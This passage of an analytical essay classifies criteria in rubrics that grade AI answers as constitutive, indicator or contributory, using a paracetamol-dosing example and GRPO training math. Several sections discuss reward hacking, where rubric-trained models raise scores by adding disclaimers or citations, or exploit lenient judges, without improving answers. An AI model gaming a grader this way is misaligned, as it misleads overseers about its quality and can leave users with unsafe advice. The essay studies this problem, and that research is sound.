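# Constitutive and indicator criteria in rubrics for grading AI answers

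## How rubrics score AI answers and become training targets

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for scoring an answer. Teachers have long used rubrics to mark essays, and AI developers now use them to score answers from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A rubric for a medical question might give five points for the right dose and two for clear headings. Developers use the scores to compare models, pick the best of several answers, or train a model to write higher-scoring ones. These uses all depend on how the criteria relate to the quality people want. Some criteria describe part of what makes an answer good, while others describe a feature that good answers usually have.

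The word "rubric" originally referred to the red letters with which monks opened the sections of a copied book. According to education researcher James Popham's *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (ASCD, 1997), specialists in educational measurement borrowed the word for the rules they used to score students' compositions. Popham thought most rubrics of the time were useless for teaching. One fault he listed, which has returned with AI, is that teachers focus so much on one particular test that they teach to it, and their students then do poorly on a different test of the same skill.

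Rubrics for language models tend to be finer-grained than a teacher's. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes holistic rubrics, which give one overall judgment, from analytic rubrics, which grade several dimensions separately, and atomic rubrics, which consist of yes-or-no questions. HealthBench, the medical test that provides much of the evidence on rubrics, uses atomic rubrics.

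Developers use rubrics where no program can check the answer. A program can compare the final number in a mathematics problem with the known one, or run tests on code, but it mostly can't check answers in medicine, law and research. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a good reply to a patient has to be correct, complete, relevant and safe. Two good replies may also have hardly a sentence in common. A language model could give a single overall mark instead, but nobody could see where the mark came from, whereas a rubric shows which requirement the answer missed.

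### A question about paracetamol

Suppose an adult with back pain, who is also taking a cold remedy, asks a chatbot how much paracetamol is safe. A 20-point rubric for the answer could look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States the correct maximum for 24 hours | 5 |
| Warns that the cold remedy may contain paracetamol and counts toward the total | 5 |
| Cites a named source | 3 |
| Mentions limitations of the advice | 3 |
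| Suggests asking a pharmacist | 2 |
| Uses clear headings | 2 |

Official sources agree on the facts behind the first two items. *Paracetamol for adults*, from Britain's NHS, sets the limit at eight 500 mg tablets (4,000 mg) in 24 hours and advises against combining paracetamol with cold and flu remedies that contain it. *Don't Overuse Acetaminophen*, from the US drug regulator, the FDA, uses the American name for paracetamol and applies the same 4,000 mg limit to all of a person's medicines together. More than 600 medicines contain the drug, and an overdose can cause severe liver damage.

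Some arithmetic shows why the warning carries as many points as the maximum. Take a remedy with 500 mg of paracetamol in each dose. A person who has four doses of it and eight tablets in a day has swallowed 6,000 mg, and believes they have kept to the limit. (For some people even 4,000 mg may be too much: the NHS notes that adults under 50 kg may need a lower dose.)

The question is only about safety, not about how well paracetamol works for back pain. On effectiveness, NICE says in its guidance for patients in England, *Anti-inflammatory drugs for low back pain*, that health professionals should not offer paracetamol on its own.

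The four smaller items have counterparts in real rubrics. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave physicians 73 general criteria to draw on when writing rubrics for particular cases in *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese medical benchmark. These criteria include naming guidelines or authoritative organizations, helping users understand the limitations of a recommendation, encouraging them to work with health professionals, and structuring treatment recommendations clearly.

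### From criteria to a score

Checking thousands of answers against a dozen criteria each is slow work for people, so a second language model, called the judge, decides whether each answer meets each criterion.

HealthBench applies this procedure on a large scale. OpenAI released it in May 2025 with its own model GPT-4.1 as the judge, according to *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), from the health-technology news site HTN. Zheng and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria, which cover 5,000 health conversations with a median of 11 criteria each. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) says that more than 230 million people bring health questions to ChatGPT each week, and describes how physicians' reviews of example answers become rubrics for measuring new models.

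The judge's instructions appear in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the test. The judge writes a short explanation and then returns true or false. If a criterion has several parts, the answer must meet all of them, unless they are examples introduced by words like "such as" or "including". For instance, if an answer to the paracetamol question mentions that cold remedies contain paracetamol but not that this counts toward the total, it earns none of the five points for the warning.

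The judge grades each criterion in a separate request. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written search summaries, used HealthBench's judge this way on 41,180 criteria. The study also compared the judge's verdicts with physicians' verdicts on a sample of HealthBench answers. Agreement was 0.707 on macro-F1, where 1 is perfect, so the judge's verdicts are useful but far from fully reliable.

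The verdicts then become one number. Write *w*<sub>j</sub> for the points of criterion *j*, and let *c*<sub>j</sub> be 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. The score is the sum of the points earned, divided by the highest sum an answer could earn:

$$S = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

If an answer to the paracetamol question gives the right maximum dose, includes the warning and suggests consulting a pharmacist, it gets 12 of the 20 points, for a score of 0.60.

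HealthBench also has criteria with negative points, which describe faults. If the judge finds the fault, its points reduce the numerator but leave the denominator unchanged. A single conversation can therefore score below zero, but the average over all conversations is limited to between 0 and 1, according to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026).

Other researchers treat faults differently, and the choice matters more than one might expect. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a public reimplementation of the test, illustrates the scoring with a question about starting insulin. Four positive criteria are worth 22 points together. Inventing clinical information costs 8 points and an overly complex explanation costs 2. A blank answer scores 0 out of 22. In the formula of Mahmoud and colleagues, an answer earns the points of every fault it avoids, and the denominator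 includes those points too, so the same blank answer would get 10 out of 32, or about 0.31. (The criteria in their own training data all had positive weights, so the problem did not arise there.)

Both formulas are weighted sums. *ExecRubrics* (2026) identifies their underlying assumption that each criterion contributes to the score independently of the rest.

### Choosing answers and training models

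The simpler use of the score is best-of-n selection. A model writes n answers to the same question, the judge scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. The model does not change. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) tested judges in a slight variation of this setup, where the judge read the whole rubric at once and scored each answer from 0 to 100. A larger n means more optimization pressure, that is, stronger selection for a high score.

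Reinforcement learning changes the model, which researchers call the policy during training. For any prompt, the policy assigns a probability to each possible answer. The training program samples answers from the policy, has the judge score them, and shifts probability toward the answers that scored well. These shifts add up over many rounds, and the policy may end up producing answers that it would almost never have written at the start.

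Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced a method now common for this, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It compares answers to the same prompt with one another. For a group of *G* answers with scores *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r*<sub>G</sub>, each answer gets an "advantage", which is its distance from the group's mean in units of the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

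Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely, within limits on how far a single update may move the policy. Here is how it would go with four answers to the paracetamol question:

| Answer | Criteria met | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | maximum, headings | 0.35 | −1.41 |
| B | maximum, warning, headings | 0.60 | 0 |
| C | maximum, warning, pharmacist | 0.60 | 0 |
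| D | maximum, warning, source, pharmacist, headings | 0.85 | +1.41 |

All four answers earn the five points for stating the correct maximum. This raises every score and the mean by the same amount, so one of the two heaviest items in the rubric has no effect on this update. Only criteria on which the answers differ can affect it. Answer D scores higher than answer C because it names a source and has headings. If all four had scored the same, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt, a limitation that *RePO* (2025) describes. GRPO also assigns the same advantage to every word of an answer, so the update makes D as a whole more likely and does not single out the sentences that earned the points.

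Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined rubrics with GRPO in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They had strong language models write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, working from a reference answer. In the weighted sum, essential criteria counted 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a "pitfall" 0.9. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on these rubrics, using groups of 16 answers per prompt. Much of the later evidence involves this study or HealthBench.

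The best version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a model whose judge had marked answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was up to 7%. HealthBench itself grades answers with rubrics, so the larger gain mainly shows that training on one set of criteria carries over to another. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond was measured without a rubric.

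The best results in the study came from a judge that read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark, rather than from the weighted sum. Rubrics written for the particular prompt also did better than a fixed list of generic criteria, such as conciseness. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to the generic list missing each question's requirements and common errors.

### Goodhart's law

A score that guides selection or training is a proxy for a goal. For the paracetamol question, the goal, G, is an answer that serves the person asking, and the measure, M, is the rubric score. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone relies on them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which optimizing M can break its relationship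 with G.

In the regressional form, M equals G plus some error, so selecting for a high M also selects for a large error, and the winner is predictably worse than its score. In the causal form, someone intervenes on M, or on something that affects it, in a way that does not carry over to G, and the two stop moving together. In the extremal form, optimization pushes M far outside the range in which people observed its relationship with G, and the relationship is different there. In the adversarial form, another agent exploits the selection on M to pursue its own goals.

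Best-of-n selection is enough to produce the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Training can also change the answers themselves, without any ill intent from the model, because each update favors whatever raised the score. Researchers call it reward hacking when the optimized score rises while the answers move away from the quality it was meant to measure. Mahmoud and colleagues have measured this in policies trained on rubrics.

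How far M can drift from G depends on what the criteria name. Omitting the warning about the cold remedy from an otherwise good answer makes the answer itself worse, because the person may swallow a dangerous amount. The same is true of omitting the correct maximum. If the answer includes both but doesn't name its source, every figure is still right, and a person who follows the advice is just as safe. The citation earns its three points mostly as a sign of a correct answer, because answers that name the NHS tend to have the NHS's number. The first two items differ in kind from the citation, but a point from any of the three counts the same in the total.

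## What makes a criterion constitutive or an indicator

We can tell from the paracetamol question itself that a warning about the cold remedy makes an answer better, but we know that a citation is a sign of a better answer only from experience with other answers.

### Definitions

Let *a* be an answer and *t* the task it responds to. The quality of the answer, *G*, depends on certain facts about it, *c*<sub>1</sub> to *c*<sub>k</sub>:

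$$G_t(a) = f_t\big(c_1(a),\, c_2(a),\, \dots,\, c_k(a)\big)$$

A criterion is constitutive if the feature it names is one of these arguments and the function depends on it, meaning that changing this argument changes the result for at least one setting of the others. For the paracetamol question, the arguments include whether the answer states the correct maximum, whether it says that the cold remedy counts toward the total, and whether the person can understand it. The maximum belongs on the list because the person asked how much is safe. We can know this without collecting a sample of answers, so the link also holds for answers that no model has written yet.

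The subscript *t* is there because an answer can be good only as an answer to some question. The philosopher Peter Geach argued in *Good and Evil* that "good" works like "big". A big flea is not a big animal, because it is only big for a flea. Similarly, a reply that is excellent for a question about paracetamol would be useless for one about ibuprofen.

An indicator criterion names a feature that is not among the arguments but that tends to accompany quality. If *I* is 1 when an answer has the feature and 0 when it doesn't, then among the answers people have observed

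$$P(\text{good} \mid I=1) > P(\text{good} \mid I=0)$$

In a hypothetical set of 100 answers to the paracetamol question, an answer counts as good if it has both the correct maximum and the warning. Fifty answers cite a source, and 45 of those are good. Of the 50 that don't, 25 are good. The probability of a good answer is 0.9 with a citation and 0.5 without one, so the citation is a useful indicator for these 100 answers. It wouldn't be useful for a model that cites a source in every answer, because the good and bad answers would all have a citation.

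In programming, one indicator is the number of stars that users give a project on the code-sharing site GitHub. Ralph, Kuutila and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Software Metrology*, warn that a researcher who measures quality by counting stars conflates quality with popularity. They also describe the more general mistake of confusing a metric with the property it is supposed to track, for example by assuming that the number of reports in an issue tracker is the number of problems with the product.

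A criterion that asks for clear headings fits neither definition well. Headings can help a worried reader find the warning, so they are more than a sign of a good answer, but they matter only because they help. A criterion like this is contributory, meaning that it names a feature that causes something good.

Georg Henrik von Wright worked out the structure of such cases in *Instrumental and Technical Goodness*, using the example of a man carving meat who says that one knife is better than another because it is sharper. Von Wright finds two links between the knife's sharpness and its being better. The causal link is that the sharper knife tears the meat less and so cuts more smoothly, which may not hold for some materials. The logical link is that a knife that cuts more smoothly necessarily serves the man's purpose better, because he wants smooth slices. Sharpness is a "good-making property"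 because it causes something logically connected to his purpose. It would be no particular virtue if he wanted to cut the pages of a book.

Headings are like the sharp edge. They can make advice easier to understand, and being easy to understand is part of being a good answer to a member of the public. Whether they do is a question of fact. They probably help in an answer of 800 words but not in one of three sentences. Von Wright also considers a man who prefers a knife for its looks, or because it belonged to his grandfather, and concludes that this preference has nothing to do with how good the knife is as a tool. The same applies to a grader who likes the look of headings, unless the headings also help the reader.

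An item can also belong to none of the three kinds. If a feature has no effect on quality and is no more common in good answers than in bad ones, its points add only noise to the score.

### Three tests on the paracetamol rubric

The intervention test is to change only the feature that a criterion names and see whether the answer's quality changes. Removing the warning can lead to an overdose, but the person loses nothing they need if "according to the NHS" is cut.

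The removal test is whether an otherwise perfect answer would be worse without the feature. Muñoz (2025), in *A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires*, advises questionnaire designers to apply a similar test to each item by asking whether its absence would change the substance of what they want to measure.

Screening off is a matter of information. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but someone who already knows the air pressure learns nothing more from the needle. The pressure screens off the needle. Similarly, let *C* stand for all the constitutive facts about an answer. They screen off an indicator *I* if

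$$P(\text{good} \mid C, I) = P(\text{good} \mid C)$$

The test gives a trivial result if *C* already includes the criterion being tested, so a criterion that may itself be constitutive has to be left out of *C* first. A grader who knows everything about an answer except whether it has the warning still learns something from being told.

Applied to the six items, the tests give these results:

| Criterion | Does changing it alone change quality? | Is a perfect answer worse without it? | Is it informative once the other constitutive facts are known? | Kind |
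|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct maximum | Yes | Yes | Yes | Constitutive |
| Warning about the cold remedy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Constitutive |
| Named source | No | No | No | Indicator |
| Limitations (a stock disclaimer) | No | No | No | Indicator at most |
| Asking a pharmacist | Yes, if the warning is missing | Hardly | Hardly | Contributory |
| Clear headings | Yes, in a long answer | No, if it is clear anyway | No | Contributory |

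The table's row on limitations is based on a stock sentence like "this is general information", which doesn't change the advice. A sentence saying that adults under 50 kg may need less would change the advice, but it would earn the same three points because either sentence meets the criterion. Even for the stock sentence, the label "indicator" is provisional until someone counts whether good answers include it more often than bad ones.

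The intervention test and the removal test can give different results for the suggestion to ask a pharmacist, because the intervention test can start from a flawed answer, while the removal test always starts from the perfect one. If an answer omits the warning, adding the suggestion may protect the person, because a pharmacist is likely to ask about other medicines. If the answer already includes the maximum and the warning and is easy to follow, the suggestion adds little, though it still helps somewhat because no answer can foresee every illness and every other drug.

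Headings produce a similar split for a slightly different reason. They make some answers clearer, but the removal test holds clarity fixed because an "otherwise perfect" answer is already clear. This combination of results helps sort criteria. A feature is contributory if it improves some answers but makes no difference once the reader can follow the answer and has the facts.

Interventions can also understate how much a constitutive criterion matters. If an answer puts the daily maximum at 10,000 mg, adding the warning about the cold remedy hardly improves it, because a person who counts every source and stops at 10,000 mg is still in serious danger. The warning has its full value only in an answer with the right maximum. A single intervention with no effect is therefore weak evidence that a criterion isn't constitutive, so it is worth trying the same change on several answers, good and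 bad.

Screening off goes wrong when the list of constitutive facts is incomplete. Of the 100 imagined answers, 70 have both the maximum and the warning, and 45 of those 70 have a citation. Suppose a stricter grader calls an answer good only if it also mentions the lower dose for people under 50 kg, and that 27 of the 45 answers with a citation do so, but only 5 of the 25 without one. Among the 70, the chance of a good answer is now 0.6 with a citation and 0.2 without, so the citation still looks informative after the grader has checked the maximum and the warning. The difference disappears once the lower dose is added to the list. The intervention test avoids this error because deleting the citation doesn't remove the note about the lower dose.

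Every test requires a judgment about quality, because someone has to decide whether the answer with the changed sentence is worse. But the tests narrow that judgment from a whole answer to one feature of it, and people who disagree about a rubric can often agree about a single feature.

### Where quality begins

A serious objection to calling the warning constitutive is that it is worth having for its effect, which is to keep the person from swallowing too much. Headings are likewise worth having because they make reading easier. On this view, every item in the rubric is contributory at best.

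Ralph and colleagues discuss the same difficulty with a tool that finds bugs in software. They argue that finding bugs has no value in itself but helps developers fix them, which leads to better software, happier users and more sales. A researcher has to choose which point along this chain to measure. The number of bugs found is easy to measure but is weak evidence of success, while a five-year study of success would be too slow and expensive to run.

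In the paracetamol example, the answer affects what the person knows, which affects how much they take, which in turn affects their liver. If *G* is the state of the liver, the objection is right and nothing in the text is constitutive. If *G* is whether the answer gives the person what they need to take a safe amount, the maximum dose and the warning are part of what they need, while headings and a suggestion to ask a pharmacist are ways of getting it to them. The second definition suits rubrics better because a rubric grades texts. It also fits how people judge advice elsewhere, since a doctor who tells a patient the right dose has advised well even if the patient ignores it.

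*G* is still a choice, and we have to make it before sorting the criteria. Moving *G* further down the chain turns constitutive criteria into contributory ones. It could even make the citation contributory rather than only an indicator, if people are more willing to follow a limit attributed to the NHS. Two people who sort the same rubric differently may agree about the medicine and disagree only about how far down the chain the quality of an answer extends.

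### Criteria, symptoms and grades

Ludwig Wittgenstein drew much the same distinction in the 1930s, in the dictated notes known as the Blue Book. His example is angina, in the sense of a throat infection. If medicine defines angina as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus, then finding that bacillus in a man's blood meets the defining criterion, and saying that a man with this bacillus has angina is just a loose way of stating the definition. An inflamed throat is a symptom, which experience has shown to go along with the criterion. The claim that everyone with an inflamed throat has angina is therefore a hypothesis that could turn out to be false.

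Stating the correct maximum is like the bacillus, and naming the NHS is like the sore throat. The vocabulary can mislead because every item in a rubric is called a criterion, even those Wittgenstein would have called symptoms.

Wittgenstein thought there was sometimes no settled line between a criterion and a symptom. He wrote that most people, if asked which phenomenon was which, could answer only by making an arbitrary decision on the spot. Doctors use the names of diseases without ever making that decision, and he saw no great harm in that. A rubric writer has less freedom, because doctors can weigh both phenomena case by case, while a rubric assigns points in advance. A model trained on the rubric gets those points whether the rubric's author would have called the phenomenon a criterion or a symptom.

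Being good, unlike having angina, is a matter of evaluation rather than fact. *On Grading* (Urmson, 1950) approaches evaluation through the sorting of apples, in an argument that Brand Blanshard, a critic, recounts in *The Linguistic Retreat from Emotivism*. An apple must have a certain size, ripeness and color to be labeled "super". People who call a gun or a cricketer good are also grading, and they use "good" in the same sense but with different criteria. Two graders who share criteria can settle a disagreement about an apple by looking at it again.

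Urmson nevertheless denied that meeting the criteria is the same as being good, or that it logically entails being good. In his view, applying the label is an act in which the grader makes a choice and commits to choosing the same way in similar cases. Blanshard objected that reasons can support a judgment, which is true or false, but it is hard to see how they can support an act. And if applying the label is a choice, then choosing its criteria seems to be a choice too, and reasons have nothing to support.

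The definition of a constitutive criterion doesn't depend on how this dispute is settled, because it doesn't equate "good" with "includes a warning about cold remedies". The function *f*<sub>t</sub> presupposes a standard for the task, and an answer without the warning falls short of that standard. Whether the standard is the right one is a separate question. Urmson thought that when moral codes conflict, people could still appeal to health, wealth and happiness, on which almost everyone agrees. The paracetamol rubric is easy to defend because protecting a person's liver is a matter of health. A rubric for short stories would be harder to defend, and its readers might dispute the constitutive items more fiercely than any others.

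### The direction of the arrow

Social scientists faced the problem when they built questionnaires for things that nobody can observe directly, such as trust or social status. They call such a thing a construct and distinguish two ways questionnaire items can relate to it. Kruasom (2026) gives the equations in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*.

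In a reflective model the arrow runs from the construct to the items. A person's trust, *η*, causes their answers *y* to several questions about confidence, each with its own error *ε*:

$$y_i = \lambda_i \eta + \varepsilon_i$$

In a formative model the arrow runs from the items to the construct. A standard example is socioeconomic status, which a researcher might build up from income, education and occupation:

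$$\eta = \sum_i \gamma_i x_i + \zeta$$

The term *ζ* stands for whatever else affects the construct and is missing from the list.

The direction determines what happens when a researcher drops an item. Kruasom notes that losing a reflective item may make the measurement less reliable but leaves the construct largely intact, while losing a constitutive part can turn it into a different construct. The direction also affects how to interpret correlations between items. Reflective items should rise and fall together because they have a common cause. Muñoz points out that Cronbach's alpha, the usual statistic for checking this, is unsuitable for formative items. For example, answers that state the right maximum may be no more likely than others to include the warning. Someone tidying up the rubric could then easily mistake the warning for a stray item and delete it, which would leave a serious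 safety gap in the rubric.

Constitutive criteria resemble formative items in what happens when one is dropped. They differ in that the literature on formative models describes the items as causing the construct, whereas constitutive criteria make it up. *Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs*, for instance, contrasts reflective and formative models in causal terms, but also describes a formative construct as formed deterministically by its items. *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses* says that the items "cause" the construct and then, in the same sentence, that "constitute" is more accurate.

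A cause and its effect are separate things, so something can come between them. More schooling may raise a person's status, for example, but a recession may prevent it. The warning is part of what makes an answer to this question good, so adding it improves the answer without any further step that could fail.

Guyon (2018), in *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs*, uses the gap between causes and meaning to argue that psychologists should abandon formative models. A psychological attribute, in this argument, is real only if it shows itself in ways that people can perceive. A formative construct has causes but no such manifestations, and causes alone can't settle what it is. Guyon allows that researchers can still combine the components of socioeconomic status into an index, with no error term. The quality of an answer isn't a psychological attribute, so the main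 argument doesn't threaten it, and the index is in fact the better comparison. Its technical name is a composite:

$$c = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

*Social connection and cognitive health* gives the example of the Social Integration Index, a composite whose items make up "social integration" by an exact formula with equal weights. Composites also suit grading rubrics because people design the standards for answers, and *Confirmatory Composite Analysis* associates composites with concepts that people design, as opposed to abilities and attitudes that researchers take to exist in nature.

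The three measurement models then line up with the three kinds of criterion, roughly:

| Model | Relation between item and construct | Nearest kind of criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective | The construct causes the item | Indicator |
| Formative, with causal items | The item causes the construct | Contributory |
| Composite | The items make up the construct | Constitutive |

Neither end of the table fits exactly. The model probably got both the right figure and the name from the NHS page, since a correct answer doesn't cause its own citation. The definition of an indicator therefore requires only a correlation.

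A composite is defined by its formula, so changing the weights changes the composite. This is true of a rubric score, M, but not of the quality it stands for, G. Cutting the warning from five points to one would change every score, but omitting the warning would be just as dangerous as before. So even a rubric made up entirely of constitutive criteria can have the wrong weights, leave out something essential, or combine its items wrongly.

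### Necessary, sufficient, important, checkable

A feature can be constitutive without being necessary. The note about people under 50 kg is constitutive because it makes the advice more accurate for some readers, but an answer can be good without it. Some necessary features are also not constitutive. For example, a good answer must be longer than three words to fit both the maximum and the warning, but adding words for their own sake does not improve it.

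Meeting a constitutive criterion isn't sufficient either. An answer that gives only the correct maximum fully meets the first item in the rubric, but the person could still take another 2,000 mg in the cold remedy.

Importance is what weights are for. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, a software framework for grading with rubrics, ran one of their trials on ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI research with 931 criteria. The weights there run from 1 for something nice to have to 3 for a core finding. A low weight does not make a criterion an indicator. Misspelling the name of the drug makes an answer worse, though only slightly, so correct spelling is constitutive and trivial. And an indicator can matter a great deal to a grader who knows nothing about doses and has only the citation to go by. (Experts who rate items as essential or optional are likewise rating importance.)

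How easy a criterion is to check doesn't determine whether it is constitutive or an indicator. A few lines of code can check whether an answer has headings, but headings are not part of what the person asked for. The criteria closest to the point of a question can be the hardest to apply. In the ResearcherBench trial, Rao and Callison-Burch had two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, grade the reports of three research systems. The judges disagreed on 27.9% of the verdicts about critical analysis, compared with 14 to 15% for criteria about listing items or going into depth. If a question asks for a critical comparison of two methods, the analysis is constitutive no matter how often the judges disagree about it.

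## Citations, caveats and other criteria that can be either kind

In the paracetamol rubric, "cites a named source" was only an indicator because the person asking had back pain and wanted to know how much was safe. Suppose instead that a hospital pharmacist asks a chatbot for the same limit to put in a leaflet, and the hospital prints no dose without a reference. An answer that gives 4,000 mg but no source lacks something the pharmacist needs, so the same criterion is constitutive in this case.

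The definition allows a criterion to be either kind, because the quality of an answer depends on the task, which includes who is asking and what they will do with the answer. Whether a criterion is constitutive therefore depends on the particular task and user, so its wording alone is not enough to classify it.

### The same words in different tasks

Readers of a literature review want to know which study found what. If we delete the references, they can no longer find the studies, and the review has failed at its job. Rubrics for research questions often reflect this. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one collection, ResearchQA, with about 21,400 questions from 75 fields and rubrics that include specific checks on citations. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, had people write 2,593 criteria for 101 research prompts. They assess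 references "where expected", and ask whether each one is specific, relevant and supports its claim. (How often models' citations do support their claims is a separate, empirical matter.)

Limitations work similarly. Suppose a doctor asks whether a trial supports giving a new blood-pressure drug to a patient of 85, and the trial enrolled nobody over 75. Pointing this out may change the prescription, but a closing line that "this study has limitations" would earn the same points without changing it, like the stock sentence in the paracetamol answer. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for expert reports, has a criterion called "Specification of scope/limitations". It breaks its criteria into smaller items and labels each as coverage or quality. This should help, since a stock sentence may be enough for coverage but not for quality.

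Some answers are unusable without a disclaimer. In the United States, a supplement label that claims the product supports the immune system must also state that the FDA has not evaluated the claim. A company that asks a chatbot for label text can't lawfully use a draft without that statement, even if no customer ever reads it. By contrast, "I am not a doctor" at the end of the paracetamol answer is there from habit. Other readers want no disclaimer at all. For *JudgmentBench*, a comparison of two ways to grade legal work, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model write documents for lawyers to assess. They instructed it to leave out generic disclaimers such as "this is not legal advice" and to cite statutes and cases in the text.

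A stated confidence level is harder to classify. If a fruit grower asks how likely frost is tonight, "30%" is the answer. If someone asks for the official paracetamol limit, adding "I am 95% confident" tells them almost nothing. But even the grower needs the right number, and the criterion "states a confidence level" rewards 30% and 90% equally. A forecaster is well calibrated if frost comes on about 30% of the nights with a 30% forecast, which a judge can't check from one answer.

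Whether a criterion about headings or length is constitutive depends on what the user asked for. If an author says that the journal rejects abstracts of more than 250 words, a 300-word abstract is a failure. Sharma and colleagues put requested formats and exclusions under instruction following, such as a request that a summary not mention a certain topic. Without such a request, headings are usually contributory at most. *Dr. Bench* (2025) nevertheless uses a fixed rubric for reports on any subject, with one point for headings and two for a clear introduction, body and conclusion. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) gives an example of a faulty rubric for a decision memo, in which clear headings earn five points and the recommendation itself earns one.

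A feature can be constitutive even if the user never asked for it. Sharma and colleagues have a category for implicit requirements, which a well-informed person would expect an answer to meet, such as mentioning side effects or costs when explaining a medical treatment.

All this counts against using one fixed list for every task. In his ASCD article, Popham objected to the opposite practice of tying criteria to a single test question, because teachers can't plan lessons around such criteria. He wanted criteria that capture the skill and apply to many tasks. But the more widely a criterion applies, the more likely it is to be constitutive for some tasks and an indicator for others.

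### Presence and absence

Researchers who study training on rubrics mostly sort criteria differently. Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, from absence-based criteria, which require it to lack something, such as errors. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Presence-based criteria accounted for 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones for 8.6%, with the rest uncategorized.

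This division cuts across the one between constitutive and indicator criteria. For the person with back pain, all four combinations are possible:

| | Presence-based | Absence-based |
|---|---|---|
| **Constitutive** | Warns that the cold remedy counts toward the total | Contains no wrong dose |
| **Indicator** | Names a source | Contains no exclamation marks |

Exclamation marks do the person no harm, but they are probably more common in advertisements than in sound medical advice. Dr. Bench's item on avoiding grammar and spelling mistakes belongs in a different cell, because correct spelling is constitutive, even if trivial.

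A writer can turn almost any presence-based criterion into an absence-based one by rephrasing it. "Does not omit the warning" requires exactly what "includes the warning" requires, and the rephrasing doesn't affect whether the warning is part of a good answer. Some criteria have both presence-based and absence-based parts, and *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counts those as absence-based.

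Ryu and colleagues trained a small model on medical rubrics with the usual weighted score as the reward. The share of presence-based criteria it satisfied rose from 20.3% to 35.3%, while the share of absence-based criteria it satisfied fell from 40.4% to 37.2%. Many presence-based criteria are about substance, so these results don't show that the model learned to produce signs of quality at the expense of quality. Mahmoud and colleagues give the example of stating that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. Specific assertions like this carried 49.4% of the weight in their rubrics.

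Their finer categories are more informative, though still not decisive. In a medical training run, the satisfaction rates changed as follows:

| Category | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Specific assertions | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Safety disclaimers | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Style and communication | 54.2% | 59.9% |

Disclaimer criteria rose most, as we'd expect if indicators are easy to satisfy. But a disclaimer is also one sentence that fits nearly any medical answer, and for someone with crushing chest pain, "get medical help now" is most of the answer. Style criteria, few of which are likely to be constitutive, rose least. To apply these results to the constitutive–indicator distinction, someone would have to label the same criteria task by task and compare the gains again.

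### Whether a judge turns everything into an indicator

One could object that the distinction disappears as soon as a judge does the grading. The argument goes like this:

1. A criterion affects the score only through the judge's verdict.
2. The judge reaches that verdict by reading text, and can get it wrong.
3. A verdict that can be wrong is only evidence that the answer has the feature.
4. Something that is only evidence of quality is an indicator.
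5. So every criterion is an indicator.

Mahmoud and colleagues accept much of this. They call rubric-based rewards proxy objectives and point out that training optimizes the policy to pass the rubric as the training judge applies it, rather than to meet the goal behind the rubric.

The first four statements are true, but what follows from them is that every *verdict* is an indicator. The conclusion is about criteria. Between the quality of an answer and its score there are three separate things, and each can go wrong in its own way:

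| | Example | Possible error | Would a perfect judge remove the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | The person learns from the answer that the cold remedy counts | The property isn't part of quality for this task | No |
| Wording | "Warns that the cold remedy counts toward the total" | Looser words, such as "mentions cold remedies", admit answers without the warning | No |
| Verdict | The judge returns "true" | The judge credits a warning that isn't there | Yes |

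The warning and citation criteria would differ even if the judge never misread an answer. An answer that earns the warning points from such a judge contains the warning, so the person has part of what they need, but one that earns the citation points may still wrongly put the maximum at 10,000 mg.

Some rubric systems are designed to reduce errors in the verdict. The judge prompt in *Dr.Credit* (2026), a training method for research agents, includes instructions to check that the required facts are present and adequately supported, and not to give high scores for generic background. Such instructions may make the verdicts more accurate, but a criterion that checks for a citation still doesn't check the dose.

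The objection is right about training, where the program that updates the model receives only the judge's verdicts. If the judge is lenient, a model can get the five points for the warning without giving it. Judges do make such errors, and calling a criterion constitutive doesn't prevent them.

### Whether quality can be put in a list

Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that graders can't use criteria fixed in advance to capture the quality of complex student work with no single correct answer, such as essays, designs and performances. If this argument is sound, it may follow that no rubric item is constitutive on its own.

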